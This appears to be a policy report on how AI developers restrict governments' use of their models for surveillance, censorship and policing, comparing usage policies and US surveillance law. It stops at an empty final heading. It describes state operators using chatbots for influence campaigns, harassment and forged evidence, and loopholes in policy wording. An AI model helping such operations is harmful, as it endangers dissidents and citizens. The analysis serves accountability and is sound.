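# How AI developers should govern governments' use of their models against their own citizens

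## How governments obtain AI models and how they can use them against citizens

General-purpose AI models are programs that learn from large collections of text and images and can then read, summarise, translate, classify and write about almost anything. A few private companies make the most capable ones, and governments buy them for much the same reasons as banks and hospitals do. But governments also police, tax, detain and deport people, and they can use the models to watch, score, silence or deceive those people. Developers try to limit such uses through usage policies, which are their published rules on what customers may do with a model, and through contracts with state customers, which are public bodies that use a model directly or through an intermediary.

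The question became public in February 2026, in a dispute between Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025). Anthropic had won a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and the government had accepted its usage restrictions. In January 2026 the Pentagon ordered that all such contracts include an "any lawful use" clause within 180 days, according to Rosen's *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's spokesman replied that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and wanted the model "for all lawful purposes", as quoted in ARY News's *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*.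 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security systems. They also told every federal agency to stop using its products, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The lawsuits that followed have so far produced one ruling for each side.

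Anthropic could at least argue over the terms of a contract, but governments also get models without any contract with the developer.

### Five routes to a model

Under a direct contract, how much the developer can see of the model's use depends largely on who runs the computers. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment in which OpenAI runs and updates the safety stack (the trained refusals, classifiers and logging around a model). OpenAI staff with security clearances work alongside the department, and the company can terminate the contract if the government breaks its terms. OpenAI says this arrangement lets it verify for itself that the department keeps to the limits. By contrast, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic told a federal appeals court in April 2026 that once the Pentagon had deployed Claude, the company could not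 see how the model was used and had no "kill switch".

Both companies had reasons to describe things as they did, but their accounts are compatible. OpenAI was defending a new deal, of which the public has seen only the passages OpenAI chose to publish, and Anthropic was answering the charge that it might meddle in military operations. A developer can monitor use and cut a customer off when it operates the servers, but mostly cannot when its model runs inside somebody else's closed network. It can still influence the model before delivery, through training. The Pentagon feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" in this way, and the appeals court found the fear reasonable, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

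An agency can also rent a model from a cloud reseller. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers models from many developers through its Bedrock service and runs them in accounts that the developers cannot enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. AWS also polices how customers use the models. For two recent Claude models, it keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may review whatever the classifiers flag, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. For most OpenAI models, it keeps only the flagged traffic, and eligible customers can ask it to keep nothing. AWS shares none of this material with developers, so they depend on AWS to notice when a customer breaks their rules. AWS can then question the customer or suspend its access. These are the general commercial terms, and a government region may well have different ones.

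The developer is further still from the government when a contractor designs and sells software that includes the model as one component. The best-known contractor is Palantir, a data-analysis firm. According to Scientific American, Claude became available in late 2024 on a Palantir platform cleared up to "secret". Rosen says the UK Ministry of Defence gets Claude mainly through Palantir. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports migrants, uses a Palantir tool to sort incoming tips. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that the tool runs on "commercially available" language models.

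A developer in this arrangement may know little about how its model is used, as a dispute over the US raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, suggests. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that a senior official said an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir, Anthropic's business partner, whether the raid had involved Claude. Anthropic flatly denied this and said it had not discussed specific operations with the Pentagon. If the official was right, Anthropic had to ask Palantir how its model had been used.

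Police officers can open ordinary accounts, and this form of access lets the developer see the most of what they do. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a ChatGPT user whom the company linked to Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025 the user asked for help with a covert campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help. OpenAI banned the account. The company had the user's prompts, could search the open web for matching posts and could cut off access quickly, but the campaign still ran. It had very little effect, and the YouTube videos that OpenAI found had at most four views.

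Part of the reason appears in the same user's reports, which say that police teams in the user's province claimed to have experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, Chinese language models with open weights. OpenAI could not confirm the claim. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machine. Developers have the least control over models released this way. They can train in some refusals and attach a licence before release, but afterwards they can't see how the model is used or withdraw it.

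Most detailed reports of governments misusing commercial models involve ordinary user accounts, because that is where developers can look for misuse. A lack of similar reports about resold models, contractors' products or downloaded weights is therefore weak evidence that governments misuse those less.

### What a government can do with one

Surveillance agencies could once collect more posts than their staff could read, but a language model can now do most of the reading. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, which concentrates on the United Kingdom, concludes that intelligence agencies can probably use AI to analyse sentiment, map relationships and predict people's movements. These findings are inferences from leaks, procurement notices and cautious public statements, because the agencies disclose little. The study also cites press reports that in early 2025 the United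 States used AI to review foreign students' social media accounts in a programme known as "Catch and Revoke". The students were visa holders, not citizens, but the technique would work just as well on citizens' posts.

Governments can also use models to help decide what happens to a particular person. ICE agents carry Mobile Fortify, an app that compares faces and fingerprints with government records. According to Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*, the app misidentified one woman twice during an immigration raid, although ICE has called its results "definitive". FedScoop found that, as of January 2026, ICE had set up no way for people to appeal against the app's results. Mobile Fortify is a specialised matching system, but general-purpose models are starting to be used for similar work. ICE has used OpenAI's GPT-4 to score job applicants' résumés.

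US rules require extra checks for "high-impact" AI, defined as AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, presumed that 46 of its active AI uses were high-impact, then decided they were not, mostly because the tools only support human decisions. One of them is a Palantir tool that draws on rap sheets and warrants to give officers addresses. Officers make the arrests, but the tool helps determine whose homes they go to, so it seems generous to treat it as mere support.

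The fullest record of censorship, official deception and forged evidence comes from the user account that OpenAI tied to Chinese law enforcement. It calls for some caution because the user was editing status reports, whose writers have an incentive to exaggerate, and OpenAI could match only some of the claims to visible activity. The reports described systematic use of AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing, but it is often unclear which steps involved AI.

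The censorship was largely indirect. Operators said they had posted abuse at a critic named Hui Bo on X, provoked him into replying, and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies so that the platform's automatic systems would restrict him. When OpenAI checked in November 2025, X had restricted the account, but OpenAI could not establish why. A model makes this work easier because it can word each insult and complaint a little differently. Models refuse some of these requests. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a later group of accounts, apparently supporting Beijing's priorities, that asked for insults against the dissident Li Ying; the models declined to write personal attacks on him.

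In deceptive official communication, a government misleads people about who is speaking or what happened. According to the same Chinese user, operators posed as US immigration officials and warned a dissident, apparently living in America, that their public statements had broken the law. A government can also deceive in its own name. For example, an interior ministry could publish an AI-made video that shows marchers throwing stones at a march that was actually peaceful, and viewers would have good reason to believe the footage was real.

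Fabricated evidence has a different audience, because the forger wants a court, an employer or a platform to act against somebody. The user described false reports against a pro-Taiwan account on X, some of which included AI-generated "screenshots" as proof. The user also quoted a Chinese security official who spoke of forging US county court documents and presenting them to a social media company to get material taken down. The official said the attempt was never completed but "showed potential" (OpenAI's paraphrase).

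Most government use looks nothing like this. The Pentagon's portal for unclassified work, GenAI.mil, had more than two million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) lists the intended tasks as summarising policy documents, drafting procurement papers and generating compliance checklists. Officials who spoke to Nextgov for *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) added disaster planning and reconciling supply records. Legitimate use also extends beyond paperwork. In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), published during the dispute, Anthropic's chief executive counted intelligence analysis among Claude's accepted uses.

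Developers have difficulty separating harmful tasks from harmless ones because both often involve the same operation. Sorting ten thousand messages by topic is clerical work if they are maintenance requests, but a step towards detaining people if they are anonymous tips about neighbours' immigration status. The model may receive almost identical requests in both cases, so a rule that names only the operation will either block the clerical work or allow the abuse. A workable rule also has to depend on whom the agency is targeting and what happens to them next.

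### Limits on the state and limits on its supplier

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and the First Amendment protects speech, but both restrain only the government, a limit lawyers call the state action doctrine. A private company that reads its users' messages may break a statute or a contract, but it does not violate the Fourth Amendment unless it is acting as the government's agent. Likewise, a developer does not ordinarily violate the Constitution by selling a model to an agency, even if the agency later uses the model unconstitutionally.

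Critics see a loophole in the arrangement. Jason Koebler, a co-founder of the news site 404 Media, argues in The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026) that surveillance contractors do things for which the government itself would need a warrant. This is a journalist's description, not a court's holding, but it correctly identifies agencies' incentive to buy what they are not allowed to collect themselves.

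Other legal systems vary in whether they bind companies as well as governments. The European Convention on Human Rights also binds states, but EU data protection law puts duties directly on companies, and South Africa's bill of rights can apply to private parties. Countries with strict rules for companies may still regulate their intelligence agencies loosely. Privacy International found that the UK continues to exempt its intelligence agencies from many of the rules it makes.

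A developer can normally refuse to sell its models to a government because private companies can choose their customers, whereas a government agency owes constitutional duties to everyone it governs. Anti-discrimination law, existing contracts and emergency powers can limit that choice. Under the US Defense Production Act, for example, the president can require companies to put defence orders first. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, disagrees with Anthropic's position but accepts that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business" (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, 2026). He objects to a supplier that takes the business, becomes essential to military work and then reserves control over lawful uses.

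### Using a model and demanding its users' records

Governments also ask AI companies for records of what people have typed into a chatbot, and an agency can do this without using the model itself. The request usually comes with a warrant or another legal order, which the company cannot decline as it could decline a sale. It can only comply or contest the order's validity or breadth.

Abdalla (2026), in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a newer form of government demand, the "reverse search". Investigators start from a prompt and ask who entered it, rather than asking for a known suspect's records. In one American case, a ChatGPT user had shared some prompts with an undercover officer in an anonymous chat, and the government used them to seek the user's identity. The investigation concerned child safety, and Abdalla considers the request properly limited, but the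 same method could identify everyone who asked a chatbot about a protest.

A usage policy does little when a government demands users' conversations from the company, because the government is not the one using the model. How much the company stores matters more, since it cannot hand over conversations it never kept. But storing less also makes it harder to monitor state customers, because suppliers can use logs to catch an abusive agency. A government can demand those logs for as long as they exist.

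## Choosing which government uses to prohibit

Logs help a developer catch an abusive agency only if the developer has already decided what counts as abuse. It sets that out in its usage policy, which it applies through customer contracts and through training. Under SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service*, for example, every business customer of xAI (which makes the Grok models and now calls itself SpaceXSI) agrees to follow the company's acceptable use policy. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that many developers describe training with human feedback, in which people's ratings steer a model's behaviour, as a way to make the model less likely to break the policy. Unless somebody retrains the model, the refusals it learned go wherever it goes, including into closed networks that the developer can't see.

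### Bans, approvals and silence

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans a long list of surveillance and policing uses for everyone, but Anthropic lets some governments negotiate exceptions. The policy covers direct customers and people who reach Claude through cloud providers and resellers. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. Anthropic reserves the right to sign contracts with some government customers that "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities". The contract's restrictions and safeguards must be adequate, "in Anthropic's judgment", to mitigate the harms.

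The clause gives Anthropic broad discretion to make exceptions. It doesn't name any use that a contract can never permit, limit exceptions to particular agencies or countries, or require Anthropic to publish them. Under this wording, Anthropic could let a police force run facial recognition while still listing it as prohibited on its public page.

The same clause appeared in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect that June. The company's first exceptions, announced in *Expanding access to Claude for government*, let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as spotting covert influence campaigns. Its restrictions on disinformation, weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations stayed in place. The exceptions had probably grown by February 2026, because Anthropic was defending only two limits in its dispute with the Pentagon,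 while the 2024 policy had banned much more, including "battlefield management applications". Anthropic says that its contracts with the Pentagon never included mass domestic surveillance, but the public can't check this or see what the contracts did include.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, forbid national security, law enforcement or intelligence uses "without our review and approval". The equivalent line in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) named national security and intelligence but not law enforcement. OpenAI may also waive some other restrictions for a particular partner and use. But it holds every such customer to its Principles for National Security Partnerships, published in July 2026, which rule out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment, and uses that evade the law or oversight.

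Prior approval suits a narrow request, such as one from a police laboratory that wants to transcribe interviews. It is much less suited to a general-purpose portal such as the Pentagon's GenAI.mil, because nobody can review so many users' tasks in advance. For such a portal, a developer has to approve broad kinds of use and trust the agency to stay within them.

OpenAI compares its process to common law, with decisions on individual requests building up "case law". But it promises to share these precedents only "with the company", meaning its own staff. Common law restrains judges partly because outsiders can read past judgments and object when a new one departs from them, which nobody outside OpenAI will be able to do.

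It is also not certain that the principles override older contracts. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) applies them to current partnerships, including the company's work with the Department of War. But OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) says customers' existing agreements continue to apply, "including any express permissions". If an older contract expressly permits something the principles exclude, the customer will presumably rely on the contract.

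Google and SpaceXSI have no special rule for governments. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids tracking or monitoring people without their consent. Read literally, this would prohibit most police surveillance, since suspects rarely consent to it. But Google lists the ban among examples of dangerous or illegal activity, so police could argue that it covers only unlawful tracking. Google may also make exceptions where harms "are outweighed by substantial benefits to the public", and police would claim such benefits for all their surveillance.

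SpaceXSI's acceptable use policy (2026) has no clause on surveillance, censorship or government users. The company tells customers to obey the law and forbids, among other things, stalking, forged evidence and espionage. If the company enforced the espionage ban literally, it would exclude every intelligence agency, so it probably didn't write the ban with governments in mind. For most police work, these rules come close to the "all lawful purposes" terms that the Pentagon demanded from Anthropic.

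Microsoft's Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct combines general rules with a few written specifically for police. Version 2.0 dates from April 2025, and Microsoft still applied the code in its 2026 product terms.

Meta restricts how its downloadable Llama models are used mainly through a licence. In November 2024 it sought US government users, including the military, with partners such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir, Fortune (2024) reported. A government agency whose plan would break the licence or its use policy can email Meta, which considers requests case by case, according to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*. But Meta cannot see what anyone types into a downloaded copy, so an agency that never asks runs little risk of being caught. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* gives an email address for reporting violations, which helps only if somebody else notices one. Meta has more control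 over its newer hosted service. Users of that service accept a separate policy, and Meta keeps their content as needed to detect violations, according to the August 2026 terms copied by ConductAtlas.

### What each company rules out

The table compares the published rules of five of these companies, leaving out Meta. Negotiated contracts may differ.

| Government use | Anthropic | OpenAI | Microsoft | Google | SpaceXSI |
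|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No tracking without consent, including in police investigations | No monitoring of private or sensitive information without the person's permission; no mass domestic surveillance | No unlawful tracking; no ongoing surveillance without consent | No tracking without consent | No specific rule; bans stalking |
| Predictive policing | Bans it by name | No predicting a person's offending "based solely" on traits or profiling | Much the same, with an exception for supporting human assessments based on verifiable facts | No specific rule | No specific rule |
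| Biometric identification | No facial recognition to target or track people without consent | No real-time identification in public; no face databases without consent | No facial recognition for US state or local police; no live matching on police mobile cameras anywhere | No use of biometrics without legally required consent | No specific rule |
| Social scoring | No scoring "without notification or their consent" | No scoring on social behaviour or personal traits | No scoring that leads to unfair or harmful treatment | No specific rule | No specific rule |
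| Censorship for a government | Bans it by name | No specific rule; bans interference with human rights | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Decisions to arrest or charge | No making or suggesting them | No automating them without human review | No consequential decisions without appropriate human oversight | No automated decisions that harm rights without human supervision | No high-stakes automated decisions |

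Several of these bans are narrower than they look. OpenAI's rule on predicting crime may not cover a police tool that adds one old arrest to a personality profile, because the tool no longer relies "solely" on the profile. The rule also doesn't cover forecasts of which streets will have burglaries, because they don't assess individuals. Microsoft uses nearly the same words, and says it designed its code of conduct to fit emerging regulations such as the EU's AI Act. This overlap with the law makes compliance easier for a company that sells in Europe, but it also means the policy may add little to the law there.

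OpenAI forbids real-time biometric identification in public spaces, but its rule doesn't cover matching faces in recorded footage. Microsoft's ban on facial recognition for US police covers state and local forces but not federal agencies such as ICE. Microsoft also bans any police force in the world from using live facial recognition on mobile cameras. This second rule would keep tools like Mobile Fortify, an app that ICE agents carry, off Microsoft's services.

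Anthropic has loosened its rule on social scoring. In 2024 it banned rating people on their trustworthiness or social behaviour, without exceptions. The current ban applies only to scoring "without notification or their consent", which most naturally means that either notice or consent makes scoring permissible. A government that announced a scoring scheme could argue that it had complied, although open schemes can do as much harm as secret ones.

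Of the five, only Anthropic explicitly prohibits censorship on a government's behalf. An official who asked Claude which posts to take down would break the rule, but ordinary content moderation would not. Platforms often moderate under pressure from governments, so the two will sometimes be hard to tell apart. The Chinese operators who baited critics and then reported them to the platform would more clearly break Anthropic's rules on harassment and fake accounts.

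The companies differ most over arrests. Anthropic's ban covers suggesting a decision as well as making one, and it includes decisions to investigate. The Department of Homeland Security's argument that a tool only supports human decisions would therefore not exempt the tool from the ban. OpenAI would allow such support, provided that human judgment is "meaningful in practice, not merely formal". This standard is sensible, but a developer can hardly apply it without knowing how long officers spend on each case and how often they overrule the model.

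### OpenAI's definition of mass domestic surveillance

OpenAI's principles define mass surveillance by listing four domestic uses that the company will not support. The first is "unauthorized or unconstrained collection, analysis, or monitoring". The others are inferring sensitive traits about identifiable people and using those traits to disadvantage them, retaliating against people for lawfully exercising their rights, and fabricating or manipulating evidence. The principles define mass surveillance as domestic when a government carries it out on its own population or on other people within its jurisdiction.

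Nothing above defines "mass". The list includes neither the number of people under surveillance nor whether anyone suspects them. A detective who used a model to read one neighbour's messages without permission would seem to meet the definition, while a programme that tracked a hundred million phones might not.

Whether the phone programme is prohibited depends on the phrase "unauthorized or unconstrained". Because of the "or", a programme must be both authorised and constrained to be acceptable. This rules out snooping by officials acting without authorisation, and also collection with no limits. But OpenAI doesn't say who must give the authorisation or how tight the constraints must be. A statute offers far more protection than a memo from the head of the agency, and almost every real programme has some limit, if only a date for deleting the data. So any gap in surveillance law becomes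 a gap in the definition, and a bulk programme with a legal basis and an internal rulebook is probably allowed.

The word "analysis" does useful work, because an agency cannot escape the rule by pointing out that a data broker did the collecting.

The clause on sensitive traits prohibits a use only if it meets two conditions. An agency could infer the religion of everyone in a city and store the results, and it would break the rule only when it used them to disadvantage somebody, by which point the damage is hard to prevent. OpenAI's general usage policy is stricter because it bans inferring sensitive attributes at all, but the company can waive parts of that policy for an approved partner.

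Retaliation requires a motive, and agencies seldom write their motives down. The rule also protects only the lawful exercise of rights. If marchers block a road or lack a permit, police can say they are responding to the offence and not the opinion. Watching people before anything has happened isn't retaliation. The ban on false evidence has no such qualifications and is the strongest part of the definition.

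The phrase "within its jurisdiction" extends the definition's protection beyond citizens to foreign students and migrants while they are in the country. It is less clear whether a government's "own population" includes citizens who live abroad.

OpenAI has other grounds for turning down a programme that passes. It also bans uses that circumvent oversight, and it accepts that weak legal frameworks may need to change before deployment is appropriate. It would defend its reliance on authorisation as deliberate, since it thinks accountable governments should decide such questions. But its promise of "no mass domestic surveillance" does not guarantee that the government will not use ChatGPT's underlying models to watch the whole population, although a reader might take it that way. A stricter definition would bar an agency from analysing information about large numbers of people whom it has no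 individual reason to suspect, whatever the law allows.

### Six requests

Police might want to use a model to search phone records, social media and camera footage for a missing nine-year-old. Anthropic's 2024 policy banned most law enforcement uses but explicitly allowed back-office work and data analysis to locate missing persons. In its *Usage policy update* (2025), Anthropic said that such exceptions had made it hard to tell what was permitted, and that its new wording did not change the policy's substance. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* relayed a report that law enforcement agencies felt stifled by the policy.

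The current version has no exception for missing persons, and it bans tracking people without consent in police investigations. A parent could perhaps consent for the child, but an officer shouldn't have to work that out during a search. OpenAI would have to approve the use first, and live face matching on street cameras would also need a waiver of a rule that OpenAI says customers may "never" break. Microsoft would not let an American local police force use facial recognition. The search concerns one person and ends when police find the child, so a developer has good reason to permit it in writing beforehand.

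If a judge has approved a wiretap on one suspect's calls, investigators may want a model to summarise the transcripts. Anthropic's ban on monitoring communications covers the analysis of data already collected and has no exception for warrants, so the investigators could not use its models for this without a special contract. OpenAI could approve the work because it is authorised and limited, and because summarising the transcripts does not by itself decide anything.

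OpenAI's answer is better because the judge has already asked whether there is good reason to suspect this person, a protection that mass surveillance lacks. The main danger is an inaccurate summary, such as one that presents a joke as a threat. A developer could require that every summary link to the recording and that an investigator listen to the relevant passage before relying on the summary. The recordings will also include the suspect's relatives and friends, so the agency needs a rule against building files on them.

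A benefits agency might want to use AI to flag claims that look fraudulent. Anthropic treats decisions on benefits as high-risk but permits the use of AI in them if a qualified person reviews each recommendation and the claimant is told that the agency used AI. Human review isn't necessary when the agency grants or continues a benefit in full. This exception seems right, because wrongly refusing a benefit can leave a family unable to pay its rent, which is worse than the state losing some money on a mistaken payment.

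Which of Anthropic's rules applies depends on who receives the flag from the agency. Its high-risk rules apply if the flag goes to a benefits officer, but if it goes to a criminal investigator, the model has suggested a decision to investigate, which Anthropic bans. The software may be identical in both cases, so the contract would have to specify who receives the output. OpenAI requires human review before the agency acts, and SpaceXSI bans high-stakes automated decisions.

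In immigration work, Anthropic allows a model to recommend an outcome in an asylum case, subject to the same human review and disclosure as a benefits decision, but not to suggest whom to investigate or detain. Sorting tips for ICE, as one of the agency's Palantir tools does, would be prohibited if the sorting determines whom agents pursue. OpenAI lists migration among the areas where high-stakes actions need human review, and it requires approval for law enforcement use.

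Refusing asylum to someone who faces torture at home does more harm than most arrests, so it is odd that this split puts the refusal under the looser rule. A developer could fix this by treating any recommendation that leads to removal like a recommendation to detain.

Suppose police want to scan public posts before a march. Anthropic allows aggregated or anonymised analysis, so they could use its model to estimate turnout and decide which streets to close. They could not use it to find out who the organisers are and whom they know, because Anthropic prohibits tracking people's online activities and associations without consent. OpenAI might approve either use if the police had authority and some limits on what they kept, although it would object to using the results for retaliation.

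A rule about output would separate the two requests, while a rule about data would not, because both start from the same posts. Under the output rule, the model may return numbers, places and times, but no names or account handles. Police who find a specific threat of violence in a post could follow it up as they would any other lead, with a named suspect and whatever legal order the law requires.

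If an agency wanted to score every adult on how likely they are to commit an attack, Anthropic's bans on predictive policing and on suggesting whom to investigate would both apply. OpenAI forbids classifying people by their social behaviour or traits, and Microsoft forbids predictive profiling that leads to unfavourable treatment. Google and SpaceXSI have no rule as direct, but their rules on automated decisions would apply if the agency acted on the scores without human involvement.

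The arithmetic explains much of the hostility to such systems. The figures here are assumptions chosen to make the sum easy, and they are kind to the model:

- The country has 250 million adults.
- Of these, 2,500 are real threats, or one in 100,000.
- The model flags every real threat.
- It also wrongly flags 1% of harmless people.

Wrongly flagging 1% of the 249,997,500 harmless adults would produce about 2.5 million flags. Adding the real threats brings the total to roughly 2,502,500, of which about one in a thousand is correct. If an investigator spent one hour on each, the work would take around 1,250 people a full year, and almost everyone they investigated would be innocent. Human review, which most of the policies rely on, would be a poor safeguard here because reviewers who see a thousand names for each real threat will tend to approve cases without scrutiny or dismiss them unread.

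The same model does far better on a small group that investigators already have reason to suspect. Suppose ten of a known bomb-maker's 1,000 associates are involved. The model wrongly flags one per cent of the other 990, or about ten people, so about half of its flags are correct. Its flags are more reliable because investigators narrowed the group first, even though the model is no more accurate than before. This is why a rule based on individual suspicion works better than one based only on the software's accuracy.

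This argument is weaker for welfare fraud, which is much more common than terrorism, and for cases where a false alarm leads only to a polite letter. It also weakens as models improve. For half of the flags in the national screening to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.001%, a thousandfold improvement. Models are a long way from that accuracy in predicting rare violence, but they may already be quite good at guessing who dislikes the government, because people say so online. An accurate list of critics is more dangerous than an inaccurate one. A developer that bans population-wide ranking only because of the errors will have to reconsider when the errors shrink, so if it also objects to the government having the list, it should write that objection into the policy now.

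## Checking what the law already forbids

Some developers leave most of the limits on government customers to the law, as SpaceXSI's published rules nearly do. A developer can test this approach by picking a use that worries it and looking for a law that would stop that use. For example, an agency might want to score every adult's loyalty to the government using only data it has bought. The developer needs to find out which laws cover that agency and that data, whether they limit analysis as well as collection, and whether officials could change them without going to Congress.

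### When obtaining data counts as a search

Under the Fourth Amendment, police usually need a warrant from a judge, but only if their actions count as a "search". Since the 1960s, courts have mostly decided what counts by asking whether officials intruded on something a person could reasonably expect to keep private.

In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people lose this protection for information they give to a company, a rule lawyers call the third-party doctrine. *United States v. Miller* (1976) concerned a bank customer's cheques and deposit slips, and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) concerned the numbers a telephone customer had dialled. In both cases the Court reasoned that customers had handed the information over voluntarily. If courts applied the doctrine strictly today, the government could see most of what people do online, because companies store records of nearly all of it.

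*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made a large exception. Police had traced a suspect's movements using phone company records of which masts his phone connected to. The Court held that obtaining seven days of these records is a search, because the records reveal far more than cheques or dialled numbers, and because people can hardly live a modern life without a phone and so don't really choose to share them. The Court left open whether a shorter period would also count.

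In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court held that police carry out a search when they obtain a person's phone location history from Google. Police investigating a robbery in Virginia had used a warrant to make Google identify phones near the scene. Google logged its users' positions about every two minutes, to within 20 metres. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search, and that users had chosen to switch the service on. The Court rejected both arguments. Even a short record can show a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and a two-hour limit hardly constrains police who can pick any two hours from a complete history. A lower court must still decide whether the warrant was valid.

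Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, interpret the decision as setting a broader test based on whether the data is highly sensitive and whether the person shared it because they wanted the company to use it. On that reading, the Fourth Amendment would protect much more than location data, including emails and calendars.

Even so, the amendment mainly limits how the government obtains information. It is far from settled whether police who lawfully hold a million messages need further permission before a model reads them all. Public posts have almost no protection, because their authors published them.

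### Foreign intelligence and Section 702

Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978. Under its Title I, an agency that wants to wiretap somebody to gather intelligence must generally show a special court that the person is probably a foreign power's agent. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, removed the need for individual orders when the target is a foreigner believed to be abroad. Instead, the court approves the agencies' procedures once a year, and the agencies choose the targets.

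Section 702 had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community. When a target writes to an American, the agencies collect that message too. The FBI can then search the collected messages for a particular American without a warrant, which is the practice reformers most want to change.

Section 702 is no longer in force, although collection under it continues. The 2024 renewal set it to expire in April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*, and Congress then extended it only until 12 June. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the court had reportedly approved another year of surveillance in March and that existing orders stay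 valid until they expire. Collection can therefore continue until 17 March 2027.

Congress may restore the section before then. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that the senior Democrats on both intelligence committees wanted to renew it before the new Congress took office. Senator Ron Wyden and others, who have long sought a warrant requirement, insisted on major reforms. Some members hoped to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, but Congress had not settled this by 18 November.

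If nothing replaces Section 702, the agencies will generally need a separate order for each target, and a developer that had promised to follow FISA would be bound by a stricter law. But two Republican committee chairs have already asked the administration to draft an executive order, "if necessary", to fill the gap. Such an order may not be able to go far, because Congress made FISA the exclusive route for most electronic surveillance inside the country.

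Language models also don't fit well into rules about searches. FISA defines a query as the use of search terms, and the proposed warrant requirement concerns terms that identify Americans. But an analyst could ask a model to find everyone in the messages who sounded sympathetic to a strike, without typing anyone's name. Government lawyers could argue that this isn't a query about an American. A new warrant rule should therefore cover results as well as search terms.

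### The executive order, the army and the filing cabinet

President Reagan signed Executive Order 12333 in 1981, and it still governs most US intelligence work outside FISA, including interception abroad. The order lets agencies collect and keep information about Americans only under procedures the attorney general has approved. The Pentagon's procedures include "publicly available" information among the categories that intelligence staff may collect, and they define the term to cover data that any member of the public could buy, including data brokers' files.

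Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* gives a critical account of these rules, written by a group of anonymous readers who aren't lawyers but consulted an expert in national security law. In its example, an agency taps an undersea cable to look for al-Qaeda and incidentally picks up data on millions of Americans. The agency may keep the data if it later searches it only in a targeted way. The paper adds that officials have used "collecting" to mean searching the data, not acquiring it, which allowed a director of national intelligence to deny under oath that the National Security Agency (NSA) collected data on millions of Americans. Since 2016, the Pentagon's general manual has counted information as collected once an agency receives it. That is an improvement, but the department made it by rewriting its own manual, and it could be reversed the same way.

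The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce civilian law unless the Constitution or Congress authorises it. The Act would generally stop soldiers from arresting people a model had flagged. It does not apply to civilian agencies such as the FBI and ICE. Courts have usually treated sharing information with the police as support rather than enforcement, and a separate statute lets the military pass on information it collects during normal operations. The Pentagon could therefore argue that it may run the analysis and leave the arrests to civilian agencies.

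The Privacy Act of 1974 comes closer to forbidding political files. It bars federal agencies from keeping records of how citizens or permanent residents exercise their First Amendment rights, unless a statute or the person concerned permits it, or the record is pertinent to authorised law enforcement. Intelligence and police agencies can exempt their files from many of the Act's other duties, but not from this one. A loyalty score based on people's posts looks like such a record, though the agency would probably argue that the law enforcement exception covered it.

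Most of the Act's other duties apply only to systems from which officials retrieve records by a name or another identifier. Congress had filing cabinets and early databases in mind when it set this limit. A model can find a person's records from a description, such as "the nurse who organised the vigil", so an agency might claim that its system falls outside these duties.

### Buying data without a warrant

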